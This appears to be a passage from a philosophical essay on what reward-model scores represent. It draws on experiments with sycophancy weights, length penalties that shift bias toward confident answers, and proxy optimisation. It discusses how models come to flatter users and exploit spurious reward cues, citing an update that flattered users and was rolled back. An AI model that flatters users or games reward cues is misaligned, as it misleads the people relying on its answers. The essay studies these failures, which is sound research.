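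### Gemma's weight on sycophancy

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, so we would expect the weight on sycophancy to be negative. It was negative for GPT-OSS's rankings and near zero for Qwen's, but positive for Gemma's. Gemma's input included both the constitution and the user's opinion of the poem or mathematical solution. Gemma may have ranked answers higher because they suited that opinion, which would be rater bias in an AI rater. Or the sycophantic answers may have been better in some way that the criteria didn't measure, which would make sycophancy a shortcut.

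Gaebler and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the reward when an answer shifted towards the user's wishes, and the same penalty when it shifted away from them. For each prompt, they trained the model on whichever candidate answer now scored highest. They then measured how much higher the trained model rated a text when the user said he liked it than when he said he disliked it. Larger penalties substantially reduced this gap for all three models, even when the texts were arguments, although the training texts were all poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained under the strongest penalties, partly because the grades were imprecise.

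In a second version, the researchers refitted the weights so that desirable criteria could not have negative weights and undesirable criteria could not have positive ones. The steering results were qualitatively similar. On harmful requests, the rank correlations between the constrained reward and conventional reward models were between 0.69 and 0.91 when Gemma or Qwen supplied the rankings and grades. With GPT-OSS they were between 0.37 and 0.50, compared with 0.35–0.45 without the constraint. These correlations show that the constraint left the reward's general ranking of answers to harmful requests largely intact, but they are little evidence about sycophancy, which those requests weren't designed to test.

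The made-up case shows why a reward under such a constraint can predict rankings almost as well without a feature that its builders regard as a serious fault. If the weight on sycophancy can't be positive, the best permitted value is zero, and the reward predicts 50% where the true figure is 55%. The average loss on those pairs rises only from 0.688 to 0.693.

### A formula with an open meaning

Each criterion gets its meaning from the English words it is written in. A grade for sycophancy is wrong if the answer doesn't fit the definition of that grade, whatever led the grader to give it. The researchers could see that their first version was faulty because they already knew that deserved praise isn't sycophancy.

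In Gemma's case, we can also see the mixture of helpfulness and flattery in the formula's weights, so we know that the more sycophantic of two otherwise equal answers scores higher. For an ordinary reward model, the claim that it rewards such a mixture is a hypothesis about a network.

But we still don't know what the total represents. It could represent how well an answer follows the constitution, in which case the sycophancy term introduces errors. It could represent where Gemma would rank the answer, in which case the term is probably an improvement, since the fitting procedure included it to match Gemma's rankings. Or it could represent the weighted sum itself, in which case the total is wrong only if one of the grades is. These resemble the helpfulness, approval and disjunctive readings, and knowing the whole formula doesn't help us choose between them. So the disjunction problem for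 reward models doesn't arise simply because we don't know what happens inside them.

### Mercury and Roman concrete

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces functions with a similar example, a column of mercury. Suppose the mercury stands at 20 in a room at 20°C, and a change in air pressure moves it to 21. As a thermometer, the column is now wrong by one degree. In a room kept at exactly 20°C, the same column could serve as a pressure gauge, and the move to 21 would correctly register the change. How people use the column determines which quantity it measures and which is a source of error, so we don't conclude in either room that it measures a mixture of temperature and pressure.

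*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies this way of thinking to the internal parts of AI systems. Etiological functions come from a thing's causal history, as selected functions do. The abstract proposes "deployment functions" instead. A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its training task was to predict the next word. The function of a part of the system is whatever it does that contributes to the system's job.

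Designers' purposes can give a part a function even if the designers don't know about the part. Ancient Roman concrete is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea. According to the abstract, forming those structures was therefore the minerals' function.

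The abstract doesn't discuss reward models, but its proposal extends to them easily. If people use Gemma's reward to pick answers that follow the constitution, the total reward represents how well an answer follows it. When sycophancy makes an answer score higher than a more honest one, the total misrepresents that answer, and the positive weight on sycophancy is a malfunction.

On this account, a part has a function only if it contributes to the system's job. The positive weight on sycophancy may never have contributed anything, in which case it has no function and cannot malfunction. The total does have a job, and usually does it, so it seems better to say that the weight causes the total to malfunction. That is enough for the helpfulness reading, which concerns the total.

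A part may also represent less than the whole does. The minerals help make the concrete durable by forming plates, not by being durable concrete themselves. Similarly, a feature inside a reward model may contribute to the score by responding to visible steps of working. The feature then represents visible steps, even though the score represents helpfulness.

### When the labels and the purpose conflict

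Gaebler and colleagues' experiment on gender bias separates a reward's purpose from the preferences in its training data. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers altered the preference labels so that the share favouring stereotypical recommendations rose from 52–58% at the start to 100% at the strongest setting. Policies trained with conventional reward models became much more stereotypical as this share grew, while those trained with the weighted criteria changed little.

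The reason is that one criterion measures how much a recommendation depends on the person's gender, but none measures which gender benefits, so the weight on that criterion can penalise unequal treatment but can't favour the stereotype. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers trained the conventional models only on the hiring pairs but fitted the criteria's weights to unaltered rankings from other tasks as well.

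If we treat the altered labels as the raters' preferences, the approval reading implies that the conventional reward models got better at their task and the weighted criteria got worse. The deployment account implies the opposite, provided that the developers wanted fair recommendations. Most developers would agree with the deployment account in this case. It matches their judgment because it doesn't use the labels as its standard.

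The deployment account also removes an oddity of the theories based on selection, which can assign different contents to two companies' identical networks because their training data had different histories. On the deployment account, the two networks' scores have the same content if the companies use them for the same purpose. But the account also implies, oddly, that if one company sells its network to the makers of an app meant to compliment people, a high score for a compliment stops being a mistake on the day of the sale, though the network itself hasn't changed. We accept that what a mercury column's height represents depends on how people use it. Whether we should accept the same for a reward model depends on whether the model is more than an instrument.

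### Engineers who don't know the parts

An account based on people's intentions applies easily to Gaebler and colleagues' criteria, because someone included each one to detect something specific. Ordinary reward models, however, have millions or billions of weights that nobody wrote. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman argued that the parts of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, the argument is that engineers can't intend anything for the parts without beliefs about how they work, and engineers lack those beliefs.

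The reply is that an intention for the whole is enough to give its parts functions. The Romans intended the concrete to last, and the minerals acquired their function by helping it last, though no Roman had a belief about minerals.

Roman concrete may not be the best example here, however. Builders presumably kept using mixtures that had lasted, so the minerals also have a history of selection, and a supporter of selected functions could also attribute a function to them. The two accounts differ on the first harbour wall built with the mixture. Its minerals had no such history, but they already helped the wall do what its builders wanted. If we think they already had a function, we should prefer the abstract's account. Someone who shares Hurshman's doubt could answer that the minerals merely caused the wall to last, and that only the wall had a purpose.

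The dispute over whether hidden features have intended functions may not matter for our question. Engineers have many beliefs and intentions about the score, which is the reward model's output, so the score could have an intended function even if no hidden feature does. The dispute matters more for claims about the inner layers, such as the claim that they represent exploits but the score does not reflect this.

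### Target features and spoilers

An intended content should be compared with what a network actually rewards. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured this for a reward model that OpenAssistant had trained partly on Anthropic's hh-rlhf pairs. They compared it with an earlier version trained without that data. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text in the dataset for 19 features, and the researchers then fitted

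r = α + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + error

where each t is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α is a constant for each pair that absorbs the effect of the prompt. They call each coefficient β a feature imprint. It estimates how many points the feature adds to the score when the other labelled features stay the same.

Two of the features, helpfulness and harmlessness, were "target" features, which training was supposed to teach. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, which the model might learn by accident. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, so training turned a penalty into a bonus. The imprint of eloquence, a spoiler, fell from 1.40 to 0.81 but remained positive.

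Gaebler and colleagues' weights resemble these coefficients, but they define the reward, whereas a feature imprint only describes the scores of a network that may not compute anything corresponding to eloquence.

The regression also treats all 19 features alike. Revel and colleagues classed eloquence and positive sentiment as spoilers in advance, based on what they took the dataset to be for, so eloquence's coefficient of 0.81 isn't evidence that it is a spoiler. Elsewhere in the paper they describe both traits as desirable. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a developer can value eloquence without wanting it to substitute for help. But because the classification was decided beforehand, the study can't provide evidence of what the score is for. A company that wanted a reward model for speechwriting could reclassify eloquence as a target without changing any of the numbers.

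The same issue affects the study's main measure of error. The later reward model scored the rejected text higher in 26% of pairs, which Revel and colleagues call "alignment resistance". They also derived GPT-4 Turbo's preference from its labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice 86% of the time where both versions of the reward model had agreed with it, but only 34% of the time where both had disagreed. So when the reward model disagreed with the person, it may sometimes have been right about which text was more helpful or harmless. In those cases, its score counts as an error only if the model was meant to predict the raters' choices rather than pick the better answer.

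GPT-4 Turbo's labels don't establish which text was better. It found no difference between the two texts in 73% of pairs, and Revel and colleagues report that some of the labels may change if a different language model assigns them. They also warn of circularity when one language model's labels are used as the standard for another.

### Designers, deployers and users

The deployment account must specify whose purposes count, and its definition includes people who design, deploy *or* use a system. Suppose a designer builds a reward model to pick helpful answers, a company deploys it to keep subscribers, and the subscribers use the assistant trained with it for reassurance. The reward model then seems to have three functions, and giving flattery a high score may fail to serve the first but serve the other two.

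We could say that the score has a different content for each group, just as a mercury column can for two people who use it for different purposes. This is coherent, but then there is no single answer to whether a high score is mistaken. If we instead combine the purposes, the score's function is to pick answers that are helpful or please the user, and we are back to the disjunctive reading. OpenAI, for example, wanted both helpful answers and satisfied users when it added thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training.

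Giving the designers priority would avoid the conflict, but it isn't clear why they should have it. If a hospital uses an old kitchen thermometer to monitor a refrigerator full of vaccines, we can't tell from the kitchen supplier's intentions whether the thermometer is doing its job. Giving users priority is also a problem, because rewarding flattery would no longer count as a defect when the user wants to be flattered.

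Gaebler and colleagues expect developers' purposes to differ. They suggest that a tutoring assistant might put learning ahead of doing what the student asks, so a heavy weight on fulfilling requests would suit a general assistant but not the tutor. In their constrained version, they also leave the sign open for two criteria, which measure how fully an answer develops liberal and conservative arguments. Without a decision about which way the reward should lean, neither sign would count as a malfunction. They say their method doesn't determine which priorities a model should have, and neither does the deployment account. We can use that account to judge that a score has failed at a purpose only after people have settled on the purpose.

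### Does a reward model need a standard of its own?

On the deployment account, a score means "helpful" because people intend it to measure helpfulness. Fodor's objection to relying on a teacher's intentions applies here too, because what those people's intentions are about also needs explaining.

This objection is serious for a theory of thought but much less so for a theory of instruments, because we can say that a thermometer is wrong without first explaining how human thoughts get their content. Appealing to people's intentions isn't circular either, since those intentions don't depend on the reward model's score. The appeal answers the disjunction problem for things people make, though not for people themselves.

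The borrowed content also amounts to somewhat more than a label. If a developer uses a random-number generator to score helpfulness, the account does seem to make the generator's numbers true or false of the answers, which is odd. But no part of the generator helps to pick helpful answers, so none of its parts represents anything about them. In a working reward model, some parts do help, and finding them takes research.

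Some philosophers think that AI systems can have content of their own, not just content borrowed from people. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue for this in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, partly on the grounds that further training selects internal states for producing accurate answers. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, replies that theories based on selection gained their credibility from organisms that feed and flee, and are unconvincing when applied to systems selected for adequate language. If Cojocariu is right, a reward model probably has no standard of its own, and people's purposes may be the only standard available.

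Whether a developer can appeal to her own purposes depends on what she wants to find out. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that researchers look inside networks to predict and reduce failures in the tasks people currently use them for, so deployment functions fit their explanations better than training history does. This argument is convincing as an account of what makes something a failure. For a developer deciding whether to remove the positive weight on sycophancy, it is enough that she built the reward to follow a constitution that discourages sycophancy.

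A developer's purposes help much less with prediction. They don't change any of the network's weights, so she can't use them to predict how it will score an answer unlike any she has seen. To explain why Gemma's reward favoured sycophancy, we have to look at Gemma's rankings, which are part of the reward's history. The developer's purposes are also no evidence about whether a reward model could already detect that an answer was flattery when it scored the answer highly.

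## Repairs that move a bias from one cue to another, and what they show about the target

A developer who thinks long answers score too high can subtract a length penalty. She will probably check the repaired scores on a fixed set of answers, find that they no longer rise with length, and use them to train a policy. But the policy writes new answers, and *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that these may drift towards a different cue.

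Such repairs seem to help us choose between the helpfulness and disjunctive readings. If the score represents helpfulness and length causes errors, removing the effect of length should remove those errors and improve the answers. If the score represents a mixture of helpfulness, length and confidence, the repair only removes length from the mixture, and training will push the policy towards the remaining mixture of helpfulness and confidence.

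### Shorter answers and more confidence

The researchers used a Skywork reward model to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. From each score they subtracted λ points per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran the training four times at each setting. These are the averages at the two extremes:

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
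| Length of answers, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated correct from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and the model did not give in to users significantly more often. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the researchers attribute the changes to the penalty.

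Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedges add words, and that reward models already score confident answers higher. It isn't clear how much each contributed. The penalty might have removed hedges even if the reward model had scored confident and hedged answers equally. The researchers also chose the size of the penalty in advance instead of fitting it to the reward model's length bias, so they may have overcorrected. Perhaps a model that has learned to be brief also reasons less before it answers a factual question.

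### An unchanged bonus for confidence

An invented example shows how a repair can increase a cue it doesn't target. When training includes a KL penalty, the optimal policy's probability for each answer is the starting policy's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose β is 1 and the starting policy writes four kinds of answer, which are long or short and hedged or confident, and all equally helpful. Most of its long answers are hedged, and most of its short ones are confident. The reward model adds 1 point for length and 0.5 for confidence.

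| Kind of answer | Starting policy | Trained on the original score | Trained without the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and hedged | 40.0% | 47.4% | 30.2% |
| Long and confident | 10.0% | 19.5% | 12.4% |
| Short and hedged | 10.0% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| Short and confident | 40.0% | 28.7% | 49.8% |

Removing the length bonus raises the share of confident answers from 48% to 62%, even though the bonus for confidence stays at 0.5. The length bonus had kept that share down by favouring long answers, most of which hedged.

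The result depends on the starting policy. If that policy had written all four kinds of answer equally often, the same repair would not have changed the share of confident answers after training, which would have been 62% with or without the length bonus.

### What a check on fixed answers misses

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies repairs by comparing the policy that results from the original score with the one that results from the repaired score. The comparison covers the change in true reward, meaning whatever the developers actually want, and whether any spurious cue other than the targeted one has become more or less common. A cue is spurious if it adds no information about an answer's expected true reward once we know the prompt and the answer's other features.

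| True reward | Other spurious cues stay the same | Another spurious cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | successful repair | contaminated success |
| Stays the same | no effect | neutral substitution |
| Falls | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

The researchers classify their length penalty as a harmful substitution, using factual accuracy as a proxy for true reward. In the invented example, the repair is a neutral substitution with the first starting policy and has no effect with the second. A repair method can also change class when developers fit it to a different set of answers, or to a language model's judgments instead of people's.

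A fixed set of answers can't show which class a repair belongs to. The researchers prove this by constructing four starting policies for one reward model and one repair. The outcomes are a successful repair, a contaminated success, a substitution and an overcorrection, but every measurement on the fixed answers is the same in all four cases, even if developers know each answer's true reward. To tell the outcomes apart, developers need to measure true reward and the other cues in answers from policies trained before and after the repair. Even then, they can rule out substitution only for the cues they measured. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on such repairs, and none reported all of this evidence.

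Accuracy on pairs also doesn't measure changes in scale. Doubling every score leaves every ranking the same, but if β is 1, a 1-point lead multiplies an answer's relative probability by 2.7, and a 2-point lead multiplies it by 7.4. A repair that rescales the scores can therefore change the policy without changing any ranking.

The researchers then tested a published correction that estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. Across all answers to a set of open-ended prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 for five reward models. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer models now favoured short ones, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school maths problems, all five models ended up favouring long answers, and the four newer ones did so more strongly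 than before. Nulling did better on the whole, improving true reward for four of the five models.

### Length as a sign of a good answer

Some of the correlation between length and reward is legitimate, because a longer answer may be more complete. But length also correlates with hedging, sycophancy and the padding that language models produce when uncertain. *Reward Bias Substitution* therefore distinguishes two causes of overcorrection. The penalty may be too large, in which case a smaller one will fix the problem, or the repair may have removed something informative, in which case changing its size generally won't help. For example, a reward model that could detect thorough explanations only by their length could not detect them after the repair.

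Penalising length could favour sycophantic answers that tell people they did nothing wrong. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. They used a language model to label which answers took the poster's side. Those answers were about 125 characters shorter than the others after the researchers controlled for the model and the prompt. However, sycophancy did not rise significantly in the training experiment.

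This weakens the simple prediction from the helpfulness reading. If length is both evidence of helpfulness and a source of error, removing its effect also removes some of the evidence, and the score may become less accurate.

### Both readings fit the results

A repair can remove a real error and still make the answers worse, if that error was partly offsetting another. The fall in TriviaQA accuracy therefore needn't favour the disjunctive reading. Suppose a worn spring makes bathroom scales read 3 kg too high, and a wrongly set dial takes 2 kg off the reading. A person who weighs 70 kg sees 71. If we replace the spring, he sees 68, so the error grows from 1 kg to 2 kg, even though the spring was a real fault and the scales measured weight all along.

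The disjunctive reading also fits. In the invented example, the score starts as helpfulness plus 1 for length and 0.5 for confidence, and the repair removes the length bonus. On the disjunctive reading, the score correctly measures a different mixture after the repair, while on the helpfulness reading it has one source of error instead of two. The scores and the resulting policies are the same on both readings, so an experiment that only removes a bonus and trains a policy gives no evidence for one reading over the other. To test the approval reading, the researchers would also have had to ask raters which policy's answers they preferred.

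The study's terms don't settle the matter, because "spurious" and "successful" both refer to a true reward that somebody has to supply. The researchers point out that anyone who tries to remove a cue has already declared it spurious.

### Where the corrections lead

The theories of content discussed so far base a score's content on its past, its present behaviour or its use. On Buckner's forward-looking theory, a representation's content is whatever the system's own error correction would make it track better, if it changed at all.

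Buckner's example is his three-year-old daughter, who saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past responses fit "cat or tiger" as well as "cat". But like most children, she would soon learn the difference, so Buckner says her representation already meant "cat" and she was wrong about the tiger.

On Buckner's view, the system must be able to detect such mistakes itself. If it takes a plastic decoy for a duck, it expects quacking and feathers, and when they don't appear it has evidence that something was wrong. A frog that never stops snapping at small pellets, however often they turn out not to be flies, doesn't have this kind of content, though it may have a simpler kind.

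Buckner doesn't discuss reward models, but a frozen one seems to be in the frog's position. It gives the same padded answer the same score every time, and it has no expectations that the answer could violate. One could reply that the definition includes the words "if it is revised at all", so a score might mean "helpful" because further training would improve the model in that direction. But Buckner says that if an agent can't improve even when it has strong evidence of error, we shouldn't credit it with contents beyond what it can distinguish at its best. For a frozen reward model, that content would be something like "has the features that helpful answers usually have", including the misleading ones, which is close to the disjunctive reading.

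Restarting the training wouldn't be enough. A reward model learns from labels that someone else supplies, and Buckner sets this kind of learning aside because the labeler already does what his theory is supposed to explain. Fodor made a similar objection to relying on a teacher's intentions.

We could instead treat the reward model, its developers and its retraining as one system. That system does correct itself, as when OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update after noticing that it flattered users. Buckner suggests that a more elaborate kind of content might arise among creatures that discuss their successes and failures, so he may not object to including people in the system.

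The score's meaning would then depend on where the corrections were heading. It might mean "helpful" at a company that tested whether answers were true and solved users' problems, and "users would approve" at one that followed user ratings. A company that tested its repairs only on fixed answers might replace a bias toward length with a bias toward confidence, and then replace that with another, without getting closer to any target. Buckner allows for wrong corrections, but only because they cause further errors that the system detects. On this view, whether a score has a definite content could depend on whether anyone measures confidence in the policy's answers. That seems odd to me as a claim about the content of a network's score, though it makes sense as a claim about what the company is trying to build.

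It is also unclear what persists through the corrections. Buckner tracks a representation through learning by matching each internal pattern to its nearest successor after a small change. If the developers replace their reward model with one built on a different language model, there may be no successor to match. The content would then belong to the company's continuing effort to score answers, and the network would have it only derivatively, as an instrument does.

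A comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a LessWrong dialogue about what the parts of networks represent, similarly proposes that what a detector represents depends on future selection. Suppose a man takes a cow for a horse at night, and a friend points out the horns. If the man's horse detector then stops responding to cows at night, it was malfunctioning. If selection would continue to favour the response, he has a detector for things that are either horses or cows at night. Applied to a reward model, this proposal has the same difficulty as Buckner's theory, because developers could keep or remove the response to a cue in the next version for many reasons.

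### Is there anything left to find out?

Suppose we know a reward model's weights, how it was trained, what its raters liked and how every possible repair would change its policy. A sceptic could say that no further fact determines whether a high score means "helpful" or "helpful or long". She would use whichever description led to better predictions and repairs.

Another reply to the LessWrong dialogue supports part of this view. Once we know an object's colour, shape, texture and so on, we learn nothing more by deciding which of two invented categories it belongs to. On this deflationary view, a state is mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions. If a man who sees a cow at night thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, his state may mean "horse or cow at night".

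A reward model predicts nothing further about an answer, but the Bradley–Terry formula turns its scores into predictions about raters. If raters prefer the answer with the clearly higher score only half the time, those predictions are bad, and we could therefore call the scores mistaken. This favours the approval reading. But it isn't clear that the predictions count as the reward model's own, since policy training uses the scores without the formula.

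To pick the reading that leads to better repairs, the sceptic needs a standard for what makes a repair better. The length penalty made answers shorter but less accurate, and whether that is an improvement depends on what we want. She can use her own aims as the standard, as people do when they judge an instrument.

A better objection is that the readings sometimes predict different results. Suppose confident wording raises a reward model's scores. As with agreement, the network may treat this cue as a sign of correctness or reward it for its own sake. We could put a reliable answer key in the prompt and compare a confident answer with a hedged one, both matching the key. If confidence was only a sign of correctness, the wording should matter much less once the key is there, provided the network can use it. If the network rewards confidence for its own sake, the wording should matter about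 as much as before. The result doesn't depend on which description we choose, so a sceptic who prefers the reading with the better predictions has to accept that there is something to discover.

I think this answers the sceptic only where the readings predict different behaviour. If a frozen reward model adds the same bonus for confidence whatever the prompt contains, a supporter of the helpfulness reading can still call the bonus a constant error. This predicts exactly the same scores as saying that the model measures a mixture, and I can't see what else about the network would show which description is true. We may still prefer one because of how people use the score, but the sceptic can accept that.

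We can doubt that any fact decides what a frozen reward model's score means without having the same doubt about people's thoughts, such as whether someone who took a fox for a dog was wrong. That person expects the animal to bark, can be surprised when it doesn't, and may learn to look more carefully. The reward model does none of these things.

### Harm without a mistake

A developer can have grounds for saying that something is wrong with her reward model even if its score isn't mistaken. Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Suppose that we care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and that limited resources require 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. The best outcome is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. We start with 3 of each, for a total of 6. Since beauty is hard to measure, we maximise happiness alone and end with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so the total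 falls from 6 to 4.25.

Neth builds on a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which implies that maximising a proxy drives every feature the proxy omits to its minimum, if resources are limited in this way and the process settles on a final outcome. This isn't always harmful. If we had started with only 2 of each, the total would have risen from 4 to 4.25. Neth argues that the result is worse than the starting point if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every possible outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than where we started.

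The claim that maximising a score does harm is easy to confuse with the claim that the score is mistaken. Neth doesn't discuss what proxies represent, but in his example the measure of happiness is accurate throughout, and maximising it still does harm. A score can also be mistaken but harmless to maximise. A thermometer that reads one degree too high in every room is always wrong, but people can still use it to find the warmest room.

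The lower TriviaQA accuracy after the length penalty is therefore evidence of harm but not of misrepresentation. A developer has a reason to change a reward model's scores if training on them makes the policy worse at what she wants, even if the scores correctly measure a mixture or correctly predict what raters prefer.

Neth considers changing the proxy when problems appear, and stopping the optimisation when things start to get worse. Both remedies require some way of noticing the damage, though neither requires a theory of content. For a reward model, this means examining the policy's new answers, which is also necessary to detect that a bias has moved from one cue to another. Using several proxies at once can help, though all of them may omit the same thing.

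The choice of reading matters more when the developer tries to find out why a bad answer scored high. If she adopts the approval reading, she will compare scores with raters' choices on the policy's own answers. Where the two disagree, she needs to make the reward model better at predicting raters. Where they agree and the answers are still bad, she needs different raters or different instructions for them. If she adopts the helpfulness reading, she will check answers against the facts or find out whether they solved the user's problem, since agreement with raters doesn't establish either. The disjunctive reading is a reminder that removing one cue can leave the others with their old weights, so she should measure those cues before and after she trains the policy. She can run all these tests without deciding which reading is true. She is more likely to go wrong if she assumes that the score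 is aimed at helpfulness and that one more penalty will remove its remaining errors.
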